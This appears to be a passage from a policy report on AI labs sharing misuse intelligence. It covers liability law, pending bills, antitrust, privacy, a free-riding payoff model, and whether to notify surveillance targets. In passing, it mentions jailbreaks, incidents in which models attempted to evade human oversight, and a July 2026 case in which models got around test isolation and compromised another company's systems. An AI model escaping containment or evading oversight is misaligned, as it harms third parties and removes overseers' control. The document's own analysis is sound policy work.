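The uncertainty may affect labs more than vendors. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing. But he thought the law's uncertain status might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. Labs are more like those newcomers because they are still working out what they will exchange, while vendors have long-standing contracts and habits.

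Renewing the law would not settle everything for AI, because the law covers only threat indicators and defensive measures shared for cybersecurity purposes. The network addresses that GTG-1002 used would presumably qualify, but the Kenyan tweets would not, since nobody attacked a computer system. Daniel believes one could make a good argument that the current definitions cover much of what AI needs. He would still like Congress to renew the law for a medium term and use that time to add definitions for things like distillation attacks.

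### H.R. 9333

The bill that McGregor described in June, H.R. 9333, would build something closer to CVE. Representatives Ross, Hurd and Beyer introduced it on 18 June as the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026). The House Science Committee approved it unanimously that month, and there is no sign that the full House has voted on it since.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would have NIST, the standards agency, run a voluntary programme for reporting flaws in AI, with a national database. It defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a policy on an AI system's safety or security, whether or not anyone has malicious intent or suffers harm.

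That definition would fit a jailbreak, including one that a researcher found before any criminal did, but it doesn't cover the criminal. "Misuse" appears in the bill only as one of nine terms for NIST to consider defining. NIST would also bring people together to consider voluntary tracking of security and safety incidents, and to assess whether it would be useful and worth the cost. NIST would have three years to report to Congress.

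The text contains no protection from lawsuits, so a lab that reported a flaw to the database would have to rely on other laws for any protection.

### Lawsuits and regulators

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through discovery. McGregor argues that this gives the companies best able to explain AI failures a reason not to write the explanations down. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 other lawsuits had been waiting for the result. Courts have begun to treat online services as products that can be defective, and they may come to treat AI models the same way.

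Even receiving a misuse report could be legally risky. If lab A warns lab B about a scammer in March and lab B takes no action until June, someone the scammer robbed in May could use the warning as evidence that lab B knew. Lab B's lawyers might therefore reasonably prefer not to receive such warnings.

Legal risk could also push labs to share, because a lab that refused to join a sharing scheme might have to explain in court why it turned down warnings that its competitors accepted. McGregor also thinks companies' lawyers undervalue incident records, which are the best way to show that a product is becoming safer.

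Companies already collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which contain some of the same facts as incident reports but don't describe anything as a harm. McGregor advises companies to gather incidents internally and have their lawyers help turn them into engineering requirements. This could make one lab's model safer, but another lab still wouldn't learn that the same scammer had opened an account with it.

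Regulators can ask for documents too, and a file on a misuse actor would show when the lab first noticed the activity and how long it took to act. According to the Forum's brief, fear of regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage and legal liability quickly erodes the value of sharing. That list presumably reflects objections the Forum's members have heard from their own lawyers.

### Antitrust and privacy law

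Antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on, and labs compete for the same customers. If six labs agreed never to serve a particular company, that company could accuse them of organising a boycott. The risk is greatest in distillation cases, because the suspected copier may be a competitor as well as a customer. The Forum says its legal arrangements ensure compliance with antitrust law and protect members' intellectual property.

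Labs can reduce the risk by exchanging facts and making their own decisions about bans, which also protects innocent people from a mistaken signal.

Privacy law restricts sharing account details more than sharing malware or web domains. An email address usually identifies a person and can still do so after it is hashed, as the FTC's case against BetterHelp showed. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also requires a lab to have a legal basis for sharing personal data. Preventing fraud is a recognised reason, which would help justify sharing account details linked to the dating apps. Sharing the name of someone who wrote political tweets would be much harder to justify, because political opinions get special protection.

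Labs can avoid some of these problems by sharing descriptions of habits, such as the batches of exactly 50 tweets, because these descriptions contain no personal data. But investigators would need more time to check a match based on habits than an exact match on an email address.

### Reputation and secrecy

A lab that reports misuse attaches its own product's name to bad news, which it could avoid by publishing nothing. After Anthropic's September 2026 report, Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) described surveillance by people linked to the governments of Mali, China and Iran. Claude may be in that headline because Anthropic looked for spies and published what it found, but readers could conclude that spies prefer Claude, which may also be true.

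Publishing a detailed report can also improve a lab's image, as naming a group first does for a vendor, because it shows customers and governments that the lab is watching for abuse. Labs therefore have an incentive to publish cases in which they caught the actor and closed the accounts. A case that a lab failed to notice for a year would be more embarrassing to describe, but also more useful to other labs.

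Private sharing mostly avoids publicity, but a useful report often still reveals how the lab found the actor. If lab A explains that it looks for a particular payment pattern, anyone who reads the report learns how to avoid detection. Mandiant accepted a similar loss when it published its indicators for APT1. The risk is smaller when only a few labs receive the report, but each additional recipient could leak it.

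Labs may also dislike showing competitors where their safeguards fail. If the labs had fully shared what they knew about the biology platform, for example, they would have learned whose safeguards were weaker, and on which questions.

### Free riding

A lab might also hold back because it hopes to read everyone else's reports without writing any. A simple model shows when this makes sense.

Suppose there are n labs. Sharing for a year places a burden of c on a lab, which includes its investigators' time and the legal risk. Each lab that shares gives a benefit of b to each of the other n − 1 labs. The numbers that follow are invented. There are six labs, b is 3 and c is 10.

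If all six labs share, each receives 5 × 3 = 15 and gives up 10, so each ends up 5 better off than if none shared. But a lab that can read the others' reports without contributing does better still, because it keeps the full 15. The table shows one lab's result depending on how many other labs share.

| Other labs that share | The lab shares | The lab holds back and can still read | The lab holds back and loses access |
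|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 0 |

When everyone can read the reports, a lab's payoff is 10 higher if it holds back, whatever the others do. This is true for every lab, so sharing collapses even though it would have benefited them all.

The choice changes if a lab loses access when it stops contributing. When all the others share, the lab gains from sharing as long as (n − 1)b is greater than c. Here (n − 1)b is 15 and c is 10, so it gains by sharing.

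Conditional access doesn't guarantee that sharing will start, though. A lab gains from joining k others only when k × b exceeds c. In this example, a lab needs four others to share before it gains anything, and the first lab to share loses 10. An agreement that everyone signs together solves this problem, and all of the Forum's members signed one in March 2025.

The model also helps explain the early interest in distillation. A warning about a copying operation may be very valuable to another lab, so b is high. For the Kenyan tweets, b might be 1. If six labs all shared, each would then receive a benefit of 5 at a cost of 10, so even conditional access would not persuade them. If each lab's sharing also spared the public a harm worth 20, it would produce a total benefit of 25 for a cost of 10, but the lab would count only the benefit to itself. Somebody outside the group would have to pay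 the labs, pressure them or require them to share.

The model doesn't account for differences between labs or between reports. A lab with a large investigations team may have hundreds of cases to contribute, while a small lab may have three and need the others' reports more. A lab also has more to lose from sharing some reports than others, so it might share a malware hash but refuse to share a customer's name.

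### What could change the calculation

The Forum's arrangement resembles conditional access from the outside, since companies that haven't signed don't get the information. It may not work that way among members, because sharing is voluntary and the Forum's public descriptions mention no minimum contribution. A member could apparently read what others share without contributing anything. With only six companies, the others would probably notice, but that informal pressure will weaken if the pilot brings in many more.

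A formal minimum number of reports would have problems too, because a member could meet it with trivial ones, and the brief already warns about burdening participants with "low-value noise". It would be better to count useful replies as well. A small lab contributes when it searches its records for another lab's signal and reports the result, even if it finds nothing. GIFCT's members rarely give such feedback on hashes, which suggests that feedback needs to be rewarded.

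Legal protection makes sharing easier by lowering c. If c fell from 10 to 4 in the example, a lab would need only two others to share before it gained from joining. But as long as c is above zero and everyone can read the reports, a lab still does better by free riding.

The American record fits this fairly well. The government has run an automated system for exchanging threat indicators under the 2015 law. By September 2025 the number of users had fallen 65% from its 2020 peak, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General (2025). The law was in force throughout, so its protection wasn't enough to keep those users. They could have left for many other reasons, such as poor data or better alternatives.

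Companies still say they want protection from liability. The Department of Homeland Security recently created ANCHOR-CI, a council in which it discusses threats with infrastructure companies. Unlike its predecessor, the council does not protect participants from liability. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that Errol Weiss, of the healthcare industry's sharing centre, objected that executives had relied on that protection to talk frankly. It may be necessary for candid talks between executives and less important for routine exchanges of indicators.

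A neutral host could enforce contributions, check reports and remove details that would reveal a lab's detection methods. The Forum can do this for its own members, but a small lab may not see a body run by its largest competitors as neutral. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using existing sharing centres. They already have staff, rules and members who know each other, while the government's new centre is still under discussion. IT-ISAC would itself gain from this choice. Its experience is with attacks on computers, so it would have to learn about fake profiles and propaganda.

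A government host would have wider authority and might reach labs outside the Forum, but labs would again fear that anything said in a sharing group could reach a regulator. Strict limits on who inside the government could use the reports would ease that fear if labs trusted the government to follow them.

Mandatory reporting deals with free riding most directly, because a lab that stays silent can be fined. U.S. Congress' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), introduced on 25 June as H.R. 9477, would require developers of highly capable models to tell the Commerce Department about certain incidents within seven days. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*, the penalty could reach $2 million per violation, and each further day would count as another violation, so a ten-day delay could cost about $20 million.

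But these reports would do little to link misuse actors across labs. The incidents that PYMNTS lists concern model behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. A likely example, which involved no misuse actor, is the July 2026 case in which OpenAI's models got around the controls isolating them during a test and compromised parts of another company's systems. The bill would also protect the reports from public disclosure, so another lab would learn about a case only if the Commerce Department passed it on.

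Starting with security incidents, as McGregor advises, would make the politics easier. McGregor adds that governments should call the result AI security incident data, so that nobody mistakes it for a record of all AI harms. The same approach would suit the labs, which could start with hackers, for whom vendors already have names and indicators, and with stolen keys, which hurt the labs' own customers.

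If a sharing programme covers only security at first, that temporary limit can become permanent. Vendors can't help with fraud, propaganda or harassment, and a lab gains the least from sharing those cases. The programme would need a date for reviewing its scope, because otherwise its members would have little reason to extend it.

### The case for disclosure and notice

Public reports reach researchers, small labs, vendors and targets who will never belong to a sharing group. Three researchers at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies digital surveillance, made this case in Just Security on 12 October 2026, in a commentary on the surveillance cases in Anthropic's September report. The anoni.net community summarised the commentary in *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026).

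Several of those cases show how much one user can do. In Mali, a single consultant to the national security authorities used Claude to build a system that gathered data from mobile operators and compiled dossiers on people. Iranian actors used Claude to build and release a Firefox extension that collected users' identities from social networks.

The researchers want AI companies to treat transnational repression, in which governments intimidate critics living abroad, as a separate threat category, which would make labs easier to compare. They think OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI may well encounter similar operations, but this can't be assessed without standardised reporting.

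The researchers also want labs to notify the people affected. Google and Apple already warn users they believe state-backed attackers have targeted. This is harder for an AI lab, because the target of a surveillance operation may never have used its model, and the lab may know only a name from a prompt. The researchers therefore recommend warning whole communities, in languages and formats their members can understand.

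The strongest reason to notify the people affected is that a ban may not end the harm. In one domestic surveillance case, the finished system ran entirely on a local model, so Anthropic could close the account but could not switch the system off. Only the people under surveillance could still protect themselves, and they had to know about it first. Similarly, someone who had installed the Iranian extension could remove it once they knew which one it was.

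By 8 November the anoni.net community had found no public response to the commentary from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI.

### The case for confidentiality

A warning can also do harm. In earlier interviews, the same researchers found that digital repression frightens and isolates people and leads some to withdraw from activism. A vague warning that a government may be watching a community could have much the same effect, particularly if the lab was wrong. Anthropic, for example, had only low confidence that one of the actors was a contractor for a state security agency.

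Some of the operations had also not reached anyone. One had prepared more than 255 fake social media accounts. Anthropic banned the operators and found no evidence that they had used the accounts against real targets before then. Another operation planned to harass exiled journalists. Warning the journalists would let them prepare, but the lab would have to explain that it had seen a plan but did not know of an attack.

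Publishing details can help the actors by showing them what the lab noticed. It can also expose victims if the report describes them too precisely, or accuse an innocent person, and a public accusation can't be fully retracted. For biological misuse, even a description of what the user asked may be dangerous. The Forum says some of the material its members develop is too sensitive to release for this reason.

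These are good reasons to withhold particular details or to wait. They are weaker reasons to tell the public nothing, because labs can leave out the sensitive parts, as Anthropic did in its biology cases. Secrecy also protects a lab from criticism of its own mistakes, and outsiders can't tell which motive a lab has when it discloses neither the case nor its reason for withholding it.

Labs could settle much of the conflict by deciding separately what to tell each audience. In the pump case, as soon as lab A bans the account used to draft the fake supplier email, it could privately send the other labs the account details and the evidence of misuse. It could tell the pump maker's security staff that someone has prepared an email in the supplier's name. Some months later, it could publish the method, the indicators and its label for the actor, without naming the pump maker.

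The warning to the pump maker would be worth sending even though lab A doesn't know whether the intruder ever used the draft. A false alarm would take the firm a few minutes to deal with. If the warning arrived in time, the accountant might not open the attachment.

Labs need to take more care when warning individuals targeted for surveillance. If lab A finds a dissident's name in a prompt and emails that person, the government might already be reading the inbox. The lab could instead ask an organisation that the person's community trusts to decide how to pass on the warning. Labs would need to build relationships with such organisations before a case arose, and pay for the work.

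The Citizen Lab researchers also ask labs to preserve evidence, which a victim might need in court. Privacy rules encourage companies to delete personal data, and a lab's lawyers may worry that preserved logs will show what its model contributed. A lab could reduce the privacy risk by sealing the records of serious cases and setting a date for deleting them, but a court could still order the lab to hand them over.
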